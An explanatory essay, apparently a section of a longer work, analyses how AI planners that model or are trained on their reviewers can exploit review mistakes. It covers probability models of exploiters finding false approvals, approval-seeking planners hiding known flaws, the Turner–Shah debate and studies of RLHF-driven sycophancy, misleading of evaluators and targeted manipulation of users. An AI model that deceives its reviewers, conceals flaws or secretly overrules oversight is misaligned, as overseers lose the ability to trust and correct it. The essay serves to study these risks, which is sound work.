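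Song and colleagues prove a more general version by swapping two options in the algorithm's ranking. The swap helps if the two are the person's least valued options, but does harm if one of them is the person's most valued option, because that option is then less likely to reach the shortlist. When only one option has any value, the ideal algorithm puts it first and ranks the others in reverse order of the person's preferences, so that the options most likely to distract the person appear last.

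For options in between, the effect depends on how reliable the person is. Under two common models of noisy ranking, misalignment does harm if the person makes many mistakes or if both swapped options are nearly the best. It can help a fairly accurate person when another option is worth far more than either swapped option.

A person who chooses last can pass over a poor plan on the shortlist, but there is no further check on a plan the reviewer approved by mistake if the planner makes the final choice.

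In the bell-curve example, the chosen plan is less often bad when the reviewer, rather than the selector, makes the final choice. With 1,000 plans and a selector whose criterion has a correlation of −0.3 with value, if the reviewer approves the 100 highest-scoring plans and the selector picks its favourite of those, that plan is bad about 14% of the time. If the selector instead shortlists its 100 favourites and the reviewer picks the highest-scoring one, that plan is bad about 6% of the time, even though about 71 of the 100 shortlisted plans are bad.

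This supports Drexler's view that people should make the final choice, but not for every selector or shortlist. If the selector's criterion is the exact opposite of value, the chosen plan is almost always bad in either order. The reviewer also ends up with a bad plan about 70% of the time if the selector with the milder preference shows the reviewer only its two favourites out of the 1,000.

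## A selector that models the reviewer

A misaligned planner that knows nothing about its reviewer picks bad plans only as often as its own goals lead it to them. If it could tell which plans the reviewer misjudges, it could seek them out. A better-motivated planner could use the same knowledge to point those plans out to the reviewer.

A selector *models the reviewer* if it can predict, better than chance, which plans the reviewer will misjudge. To do this, it must predict the reviewer's verdict and have information about the plan that the reviewer missed.

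After review, a selector that recognises bad plans can find the false approvals without knowing why they passed. But a model of the reviewer can reduce the need to examine plans closely. A planner that knew its reviewer skimmed cheap plans, as in the earlier example, would know roughly where to find the false approvals before examining any plans.

A planner that holds back the plans it expects the reviewer to reject also distorts the reviewer's record. If it predicts every verdict correctly in the running example, it submits only the 1,000 plans that would pass. The reviewer then approves all ten of the bad plans they see, so their measured false positive rate rises from 10% to 100%, although they haven't become any worse at reviewing. The record now contains only approvals, as it would if the planner wrote only sound plans and the reviewer passed them all.

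### Predicting mistakes and wanting them

Being able to predict a reviewer's mistakes is different from having a reason to use them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws this distinction for "helper" systems, which people use to train or check a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly provides its training signal, and less likely to exploit one whose output has little to do with its goal. Its ability to exploit a helper is separate and depends partly on how much computing power it can use to find an exploit.

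For a selector, ability and motive combine in four ways:

| | Shares the reviewer's goals | Gains from the reviewer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Can't predict the mistakes | Chooses by its own judgement, and may have the same blind spots | Picks bad plans as far as its goals happen to favour them |
| Can predict the mistakes | Warns the reviewer, or avoids the plans itself | Looks for false approvals |

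A planner that shares the hospital's goals is more useful if it knows that its reviewer overlooks untested backups. It can quietly pass over the ten bad plans, which protects the hospital this time. But the reviewer keeps the blind spot, and the hospital's next planner may have worse motives. The planner is also overruling the reviewer in secret, so if the planner is mistaken, nobody will find out. Warning the reviewer takes some of their time but lets them check the claim. One clear example of an untested backup may be enough to make them look for the same flaw in every later plan.

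A planner can have a reason to exploit a reviewer's mistake without any wish to do harm. The planner in the last section, whose goal was to get staff days for data analysis, gains whenever a plan saves time on testing and still passes review. If it can predict which savings the reviewer will overlook, it has a reason to choose plans that include them.

A planner can also have an excellent model of its reviewer but no reason to use that model. The planner that secretly preferred a particular programming language would stay neutral however well it understood the reviewer.

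### The worst case

The most dangerous selector recognises every false approval and picks one whenever the pool contains any. Suppose each approved plan has a 1% chance of being a false approval, independently of the others. The chance that a pool of *n* plans contains none is 0.99^*n*, so

chance of a bad plan = 1 − 0.99^*n*.

This risk is 9.6% for ten plans, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000. A neutral draw has a 1% risk in all three cases.

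A better reviewer gives limited protection against an exploiter that can search many plans. If only 0.1% of approved plans are bad, the exploiter still has a 63% chance of finding a false approval among 1,000 approved plans. Cutting the false-approval share tenfold only makes the exploiter search about ten times as many plans for the same chance.

The formula assumes that false approvals occur independently, which is unlikely if they come from a blind spot. Suppose the 100 approved plans are ten variations on each of ten designs, and the flaw belongs to the design. Then either all ten variations of a design are bad or none are, and the exploiter's chance falls from 63% to 9.6% because the flaw has only ten opportunities to appear. A hospital that counts its planner's proposals may therefore overestimate how many different plans the planner had to choose from.

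In another respect, the formula underestimates the risk. It assumes that false approvals arise by chance, but a planner that understands the reviewer's blind spot can deliberately write a plan that exploits it, and its first draft may be enough. The number of plans in the pool is then a poor measure of the risk.

### A model that is often wrong

Suppose the selector's model of the reviewer is imperfect. It flags five of the ten false approvals in the pool and wrongly flags 1% of the 990 sound plans, or 9.9 on average. If the selector picks at random among the flagged plans, the risk of choosing a false approval is 5/14.9, or about 34%. That is about 34 times the risk of a random draw from the whole pool, even though the model misses half of the false approvals and about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

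In general, if a share *p* of the approved plans are bad, and the model flags a fraction *h* of the bad plans and a fraction *a* of the sound ones, then

chance of a bad plan = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

This formula has the same form as the one for the false-approval share, since flagging works like a second review that looks for unsound plans instead of sound ones. False alarms matter a lot because sound plans are so common. An exploiter doesn't need to know most of the reviewer's mistakes if it can be fairly sure of one. A model that finds all ten false approvals but flags 1% of the sound plans gives a risk of about 50%, and so does a model that finds only one false approval but flags 0.1% of the sound plans.

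The next table assumes that a selector with the imperfect model picks a flagged plan if there is one, and otherwise picks at random.

| Approved plans | Neutral draw | Imperfect model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 34% | over 99.9% |

With the imperfect model, the risk levels off at 34% because a larger pool produces more flags but doesn't make them more reliable. The exploiter needs more information about the reviewer or the plans to raise the risk further.

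The same model helps a planner on the hospital's side much less, because that planner has to avoid every false approval, whereas an exploiter needs to find only one. If it avoids every flagged plan and picks at random from the rest, five bad plans remain among about 985, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. This gives the planner another reason to warn the reviewer, who can reread 15 flagged plans much faster than 1,000. If the five bad ones among them share a flaw, the reviewer can search the whole pool for it.

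A quantilizer also limits this kind of damage. With *q* = 10%, the risk reaches the 10% cap with a perfect model but is only about 5% with the imperfect one, because the 15 flagged plans are a small part of the 100 favourites.

### A selector that wants only approval

If a planner selects plans only for the reviewer's approval, it has no preference between a bad plan and a sound one that the reviewer likes equally well.

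If the reviewer only approves or rejects plans, this planner has no reason to prefer one approved plan to another, and it will be neutral if it breaks ties at random. It develops a preference when the reviewer also gives scores, or when the planner is unsure of the verdict and picks the plan most likely to pass. It then favours whatever looks best to the reviewer, which increases the risk only if it is easier for a bad plan to look best than for a sound one.

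Suppose 99 of the 990 sound plans in the pool get the top score, and the planner picks at random among the plans with that score. If one of the ten bad plans also gets it, bad and sound plans are equally likely to score that high, and the risk of picking a bad plan stays at 1%. The risk rises to 4.8% if five bad plans get the top score and falls to zero if none do.

Which of these happens depends on whether making a plan look good is easier than making it good. A planner could raise its score by arranging a trial in which staff restore the hospital's records from the backup, or by adding a paragraph claiming that the backup is reliable. If the reviewer accepts the paragraph, an approval-seeking planner has no reason to arrange the trial. If the reviewer asks to see the restored files, forging thousands of consistent patient records may be harder than restoring the real ones, in which case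 the planner will propose the trial, still to win approval.

Approval-seeking also changes which flaws survive. Suppose a draft has ten flaws and the reviewer would notice seven. The planner fixes those seven because leaving them in would lower its score, but it gains nothing by fixing the other three. The plan is now much better than the draft, but a reviewer who reads it carefully and finds no flaws has learned little about the ones that remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in safety research done by AI agents, optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes may not resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience with human colleagues may be a poor guide to where to look. This is a prediction, not a measurement of how strong the effect is.

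An approval-seeking planner also has an incentive to omit flaws it has detected. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding an agent for the sum of the reviewer's evaluation and the informativeness of its explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this is a problem when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose a plan with an untested backup scores nine if the planner doesn't mention the backup and four if it does, and a full explanation earns three extra points. Mentioning the backup then earns seven points in total, so the planner still scores higher by leaving it out.

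The bonus may still help, because the planner can choose a different plan. A sound plan that scores seven gets ten points with a full explanation, more than the planner would get by hiding the flaw in the bad plan. Without the bonus, the bad plan would have won nine to seven. So the reward for explaining works best when a reasonably good honest plan is available. It also depends on someone being able to tell an informative explanation from one that only seems informative, and the planner could learn to predict that judgement too.

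### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against building any planner that aims at good evaluations. He considered designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. For instance, people who want many diamonds might train the actor to propose plans that the grader expects to produce diamonds.

Suppose the training works perfectly and the actor wants nothing except high grades. Some plans will get higher grades than any honest diamond-making plan because they fool the grader. The actor therefore has a reason to search for these plans, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. In Turner's view, such an actor was only ever trying to get grades that are nominally about diamonds, not to make diamonds.

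He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about working hard, or about *her evaluation* of how hard he works. At first the two versions of the boy act alike. Then the one who cares about her evaluation notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher. The boy begins to work a little less and spend more time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in her judgement, and eventually something absurd, such as a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, that she would rate far higher than any amount of work.

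The boy who cares about working hard might also adopt a foolish plan because he overestimates how much it would help him study. But he doesn't seek out such errors, and he has a reason to guard against them, because they would leave him working less hard.

Turner notes that an actor could fool its grader whatever the goal, even one as simple as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. He takes this as a sign that the problem comes from the design, not from the difficulty of describing human values. He was about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent.

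The argument applies only to planners for which a high evaluation is the main or only goal. It doesn't cover a person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun. Nor does it cover using evaluations as rewards during training, because a planner rewarded by a grader may end up pursuing a different goal. Turner also thinks the problem is fairly mild when the planner has few actions to choose from, so a selector with a pool of ten ordinary plans is much less likely to find one that fools the reviewer than a selector that searches every plan it could write.

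### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, agreed that Turner had identified an important risk, but not that it was a reason to abandon these designs. People want AI systems to choose very good plans, so something has to select strongly for them. In nearly every proposal that Shah thought had a chance of helping, people supply the information about what is good. If something goes wrong between that information and the planner's choices, strong selection will favour plans that are good by a slightly wrong standard.

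This can happen to a planner that has its own values as well as to one that seeks approval. Shah asks what would prevent the mother from raising a boy who values *challenging* work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, someone training an AI system to value diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward a plan that produced pictures. The system would then value pictures too, and pursue them as hard as Turner's actor pursues grades.

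Shah therefore argues that the two designs depend on solving the same problem. To give a planner the right values, people have to evaluate its plans accurately during training, or they will reward the wrong ones. If they can evaluate plans that accurately, they already have a grader that is hard to fool. He also sees an advantage in a planner that aims at evaluations, because people needn't decide in advance what they want. If they don't yet know whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the grader can give its highest grade to a plan that helps them find out.

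Turner accepted that a planner with bad values would be deadly, and that he had no method for getting the benefits of search without its risks. He also accepted that graders nobody can fool may exist in principle, though he didn't expect people to find one. Shah conceded that Turner's design seems to have one problem fewer, and that this is usually a good reason to prefer a design. He called his own argument loose, because an evaluation method that is 80% of the way to perfect might be good enough for teaching values, while a planner that searches for the grader's errors might need one that is more than 99% of the way there. A commenter who sided with Turner eventually agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, though he still preferred Turner's.

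The disagreement seems to be mainly about Shah's remark on 80% and 99%. If teaching good values needs much less accuracy than resisting a planner that looks for mistakes, Turner's conclusion follows. Neither of them offered evidence on this.

Turner's point is stronger if the question is only how a planner chooses among approved plans. A planner that maximises the reviewer's score automatically gives more weight to overrated plans, and may favour false approvals if bad plans can be made to look excellent. A planner with slightly wrong values favours false approvals only if the errors in its values happen to match the reviewer's errors. But Shah's example suggests how they could match. If the people who mistook pictures for diamonds during training later review the planner's proposals, they may approve the plans it learned to prefer because of that mistake.

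### Knowing why a plan was chosen

Much of the worry about planners that model their reviewers arises because the reviewer usually sees only the resulting plan, while the planner also has information about how it arrived at that plan and why it preferred it to the others.

Plagiarism is the standard example. A student who copies an essay knows where it came from, but a teacher may be unable to tell from the text alone, even if the teacher is cleverer and knows the subject better. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a more abstract case, in which one agent produces a string of characters and a second agent, who has to evaluate it, may have no way of knowing whether it is random or the output of a particular function.

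The asymmetry is therefore dangerous when the planner has a motive to exploit it. A planner that knows it left the backup untested doesn't have to guess which plans contain that flaw. Its false alarm rate is close to zero, so the formula for imperfect models gives a risk close to 100% even if the planner recognises only a few of the false approvals.

The asymmetry isn't specific to AI. People who make a decision themselves usually understand why it should work, but a hospital director who has a computer search a million staff rotas may understand the chosen rota no better than an outside reviewer. A planner doesn't always know more than its reviewer either. One that copied the untested backup from a common template without noticing the omission has made the same mistake as the reviewer and can't exploit it deliberately.

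One remedy is to show the reviewer the planner's reasoning along with the plan. If the reviewer understands everything that led to the plan, they can use all the information the planner had. Arbital notes that this requires some understanding of how the planner thinks, and that a solution making only weak assumptions about the planner's thinking would be preferable. Shah and the commenter on Turner's side both thought that examining the planner's reasons was more promising than judging plans by their contents alone. A reviewer who could see that the planner preferred a plan *because* nobody would check the backup could reject it without knowing anything else about backups.

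The asymmetry also limits a common reason for optimism about review. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research itself. Checking a staff rota for clashes is much easier than drawing one up. Turner replies that evaluating plans stops being the easier task when the planner knows how the reviewer grades and designs its plans to defeat that method. Both can be right, because most of the work that people have found easier to evaluate than to produce was not designed to deceive the evaluator. A rota is also unusually easy to evaluate because a reviewer can check every shift, whereas it is much harder to check that a plan has no hidden flaw.

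### Can reviewers keep pace?

If planners become more capable while reviewers stay as they are, the planners' models of their reviewers should improve. But AI systems can also help with review, and Christiano has asked why those systems wouldn't improve at the same rate. In December 2022 he debated this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

In Christiano's simplified proposal, people train a planner by evaluating a random sample of its decisions, with help from an AI supervisor. The planner and the supervisor share most of a single model and see the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that people rate highly after consulting the supervisor, and rewards the supervisor for accurate answers about what a plan would do.

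Alfour imagined a supervisor that could judge plans reaching one day into the future, and a planner that then learned to plan years ahead. The planner proposed something that would go wrong in the distant future, and the supervisor approved it. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this. It hadn't carried out any plans lasting years, so it must have learned some other way, perhaps by deduction or by chaining together many short predictions. He saw no reason why the supervisor couldn't use the same method.

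Alfour's first answer was that the planner learns by acting in the world. It might try ten teaching techniques it found online and discover that only the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor sees the results of the same experiments. For example, when the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor also sees the output. The supervisor can recommend a low reward beforehand if using the calculator looks dangerous.

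His other answer was that more and more of the thinking would happen outside the model, in notes, tools and other systems the planner works with. The supervisor would share the planner's knowledge but would see less and less of what determined the outcome. Christiano granted that a model with even a simple workspace can think in ways the model alone can't. But he suspected the argument only postponed the difficulty, since it amounted to claiming that an AI system is hard to align because it will become part of a bigger system that is hard to align. He wanted to know what made the bigger system harder to align, and they ran out of time before settling it.

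Christiano doesn't claim that reviewers will keep pace automatically. He said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding when it answers questions. A supervisor could be as capable as the planner overall and still fail to mention the untested backup. Sharing a model with the planner gives the supervisor access to the knowledge, but training must also make the supervisor report it.

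Turner had considered the same remedy and doubted it would help. He expected a human-level grader to be vulnerable to a human-level actor determined to get a high grade, and saw no reason for this to change as both became more intelligent. His objection is strongest against a reviewer who sees only the finished plan, and weaker against Christiano's supervisor, which is meant to know whatever the planner knows, including that the plan is a trick.

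Even a supervisor that reported everything would leave some false approvals in the pool, because the planner and supervisor could both miss the same flaw and have nothing to report. Full reporting only prevents the planner from exploiting flaws it knows about.

If the supervisor does miss things that the planner knows, keeping pace is a demanding standard. When a perfect exploiter can search 1,000 approved plans, its chance of success stays at or below 10% only if no more than about one approved plan in 9,500 is bad. If it can search 10,000, the limit is about one in 95,000.

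## How training on approval shapes what a planner prefers

A planner can favour plans that its reviewer overrates even if it has never modelled the reviewer, because it may have been trained to produce such plans. If developers reinforce whatever reviewers approve, they also reinforce habits that win approval by mistake. When the planner later works for the hospital, it may leave the backup untested simply because similar plans did well in training.

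One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how training on human ratings could lead a model to deceive. At first the model misrepresents something by accident. Raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce the ones they miss, so over time the accidental misrepresentations develop into increasingly sophisticated deception.

### A habit that spreads through approval

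Suppose 90% of the plans a planner writes early in training test the backup and are sound. Another 5% leave the backup untested without mentioning it, and the last 5% leave it untested and admit it. The reviewer approves 90% of the sound plans, 10% of those that admit the flaw, and 95% of those that hide it, because they look simpler. After each round of training, each kind of plan becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate:

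| Rounds of training | Sound | Hides the flaw | Admits the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 94% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | almost zero |
| 50 | 55% | 45% | almost zero |

Training on approval at first lowers the share of bad plans from 10% to about 6%, because the planner stops writing the ones the reviewer rejects. The share then climbs to 45%, and by that time the bad plans no longer mention their flaws.

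The habit of hiding the flaw spreads only if the reviewer approves plans that have it at a higher rate than sound plans. A high false positive rate isn't enough on its own. If the reviewer approved 85% of the plans that hide the flaw, those plans would fall to 0.3% of the total after 50 rounds. If it approved 90%, they would stay at about 5%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a condition of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far its behaviour moves from the original.

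In the ideal case, this training gives each output of the original model a weight *w* = *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the output's reward and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The selection term from the Robertson–Price identity then gives the change in the share of bad outputs, but the pool is now everything the original model might write, including outputs a reviewer would reject.

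Shapira and colleagues apply it to *sycophancy*, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one more point of reward than correcting it. Training with *β* = 1 then raises the rate of agreement to about 40%. If agreeing earns one point less, the rate falls to 8%. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time reaches only 3%, even if agreeing earns the extra point, because training has few examples to reinforce.

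Researchers tested how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

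They then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Selection with a single reward model can therefore be harmful on some questions and protective on others. Average scores don't always predict which effect selection will have, because under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a lower average.

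### An experiment with human evaluators

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seemed to show that ordinary RLHF makes human reviewers' mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

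They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the program on inputs of their own. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, counting only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training:

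| Task | What training rewarded | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's work, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests.

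Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the model backed them with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the evaluators and the untrained model's did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%.

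None of this required the models to have any information about the evaluators. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they based the training reward on the two simplest tests. A program whose mistakes appear only on complicated inputs gets full reward, and people who test it the same way will miss those mistakes.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, not training itself, caused most of the increase. The models wrote their outputs rather than choosing among approved ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained planner would pick false approvals from a fixed pool.

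### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran part of this work and found serious problems in the code. They published their findings as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

The code for the question-answering task cut the stories so short that the model rarely received the part it needed. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model never received the story. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

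The language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reinforce little besides how convincing the arguments sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the *reward hacking* (reward rising while accuracy falls) that they had reproduced with the original code.

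They also restored the missing-story problems but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing stories therefore explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but they can't fully explain why its accuracy originally fell.

Their definition of reward hacking doesn't account for wrong answers that become more convincing, though. This may still be happening when reward rises while accuracy stays flat, and it was Wen and colleagues' main claim. Only human evaluators could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't rerun the setting that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, which used the task-specific reward model, although that model wasn't given the story either.

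Only small checks were made for the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the limit in the code, and a cap on program length may also have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. The programming result is therefore doubtful too, but nobody has shown that it disappears without these limits.

The two groups disagree about whether the missing information was a mistake. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended it as a realistic imitation of reviewers with limited time and information, but object that the original paper never explains this. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but gives no reason for the omission.

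The experiment supports a narrower claim than the original one. The evaluators did approve more of these models' wrong outputs after training. But this is poor evidence that *ordinary* RLHF has the same effect, because few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about stories it can't read. It is better evidence about rewards that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A hospital reviewer who can't inspect the backup server is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story.

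Training that makes a model's mistakes more convincing can also lower the share of approved answers that are wrong, if it makes the model accurate enough. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers. If a model is right 49% of the time and evaluators approve 47% of its wrong answers, about 38% of the approved answers are wrong. If training raises accuracy to 72% but evaluators then approve 70% of wrong answers, that share falls to about 25%. So users who rely on approved answers would be better off even if the repaired training made wrong answers as convincing as the original training did.

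### Plans that people prefer and plans that help

Whether training on preferences favours bad plans depends on how well people's preferences track a plan's quality. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. In their study, 126 people followed plans written by language models, with the help of a calculator or web search, to answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions.

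Each question had two plans. Participants said which one they expected to help them more, then got one of the two at random. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 records of people carrying out a plan. Balepur and colleagues counted a plan as more helpful if people using it answered faster and more accurately, after adjusting for their skill.

They then checked how often various signals picked out the more helpful plan, where tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time:

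| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52% | 56% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred | 59% | 56% |
| The plans that six reward models preferred | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |

Users did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred, so their preferences didn't simply reflect different individual needs. The reward models predicted users' preferences better than they predicted which plans helped, matching those preferences 53–67% of the time in maths and 60–66% in trivia.

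Balepur and colleagues conclude that training on preferences can seriously misalign a model with what helps people. They are right to warn that such training may be wasted effort, but they found almost no correlation between users' preferences and what helped them, not a negative one. A selector that followed users' preferences here would barely favour either helpful or unhelpful plans.

The figures are worse for the GPT-4o agent that carried out the same plans. The six reward models picked the plan that worked better for the agent only 39–43% of the time in maths and 35–43% in trivia. Choosing the agent's plans by the reward models' scores would therefore be worse than choosing at random, even though nobody designed the models to mislead.

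Superficial features partly explain why the plans users prefer aren't always the ones that help them most. Users preferred plans with fewer or shorter steps, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Brevity did make plans more helpful in trivia, but otherwise these features didn't reliably make plans more helpful.

Some flaws also appeared only when people carried out the plan. One question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. Users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over a plan to find his major films. But several people who searched for that phrase landed on a page about *John Carter*, a notorious flop. Only 67% of the people who followed the preferred plan answered correctly, compared with 100% for the other plan.

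In a sample of 100 failures with the least helpful plans, most happened because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. Even a reviewer who checked every step for correctness would therefore miss many such problems.

These plans are a mild test, however, because the researchers had checked them by hand and the less helpful plan was usually still reasonable. Each choice was also between only two plans. The researchers didn't train a planner on the preferences they collected. A planner trained on them for many rounds might find plans that look much better than they are, or might just learn to write short ones.

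### Who gives the feedback

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three large collections of human preferences that developers use for training. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

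The differences were larger for claims that called for correction. When users made invalid moral claims, preferences in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries, preferences favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Training on Chatbot Arena could therefore encourage a model to respond agreeably to invalid moral claims, which training on Community Alignment would discourage.

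Shapira and colleagues suggest one possible reason for such differences. People who rate answers to their own questions may believe the misconception in the question, which would make them more likely than independent raters to reward an answer that repeats it. The researchers haven't tested this, but if it is right, the hospital shouldn't let the person who commissioned a plan be the only one to rate it.

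The instructions given to AI reviewers can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" told the grader to reward responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. For each quality, the researchers trained two small models, one with instructions that emphasised the quality and one with instructions that emphasised its opposite.

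After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. Training had gradually widened the gap from 0.3 points after ten steps. But the researchers had picked these qualities because they were likely to have this effect. When 20 qualities were chosen at random, the effects went in both directions.

### Training on users' own feedback

A model in training usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn to exploit only the mistakes that annotators tend to share. Users who rate their own conversations reveal much more about themselves.

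In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

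Another scenario resembled therapy, with users who felt tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users susceptible, meaning that this group rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% suitable advice.

A little arithmetic shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose encouragement wins approval from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, while good advice wins it from 30% and 80%. The three possible habits then earn these approval rates:

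| Habit | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Always encourage | 11.6% |
| Always give good advice | 79.0% |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 80.2% |

Training slightly favours the mixed habit because the model can tell the users apart. If it couldn't, training would eliminate encouragement, because the covariance between approval and bad advice is strongly negative over all users. But the covariance is positive among the 2%, and a model that can recognise them can learn a separate habit for each group. A hospital planner that saw which reviewer would get each plan could similarly learn to leave backups untested only for the reviewer who never asks about them.

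The trained model counts as modelling its reviewers under the previous section's definition, because it can identify which users will reward bad advice. But it may have learned only to associate certain cues with certain replies. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. That reasoning may not reflect what determines the reply, so it doesn't show what the model was aiming for.

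The remedies tested worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect in the therapy scenario, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was in effect a second reviewer, and the model learned a behaviour that both the filter and the users accepted.

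Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have given little warning. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what ratings susceptible users would give harmful advice. The experiment shows that training can find a vulnerable minority, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward such advice. There is some evidence from deployed systems. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering.

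More recent models also respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers didn't train these models, so the result doesn't show where the tendency came from.

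### When training creates the correlation

Training on approval teaches a planner to favour a flaw if plans with that flaw earn more reward than competing sound plans and the planner writes the flawed plans often enough for training to reinforce them. For example, a reviewer's overlooking untested backups doesn't create this preference by itself, but it does if the reviewer also likes the simpler plans that result from skipping the test.

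The same flaw can therefore spread or die out depending on how good the competing plans are. If the planner has what it needs to write a sound plan, honest work may earn the highest reward, as it apparently did once Chandna and colleagues let both models read the stories. If the task is too hard or vital information is missing, plans will differ mainly in how good they look, and training will reinforce the ones that look best.

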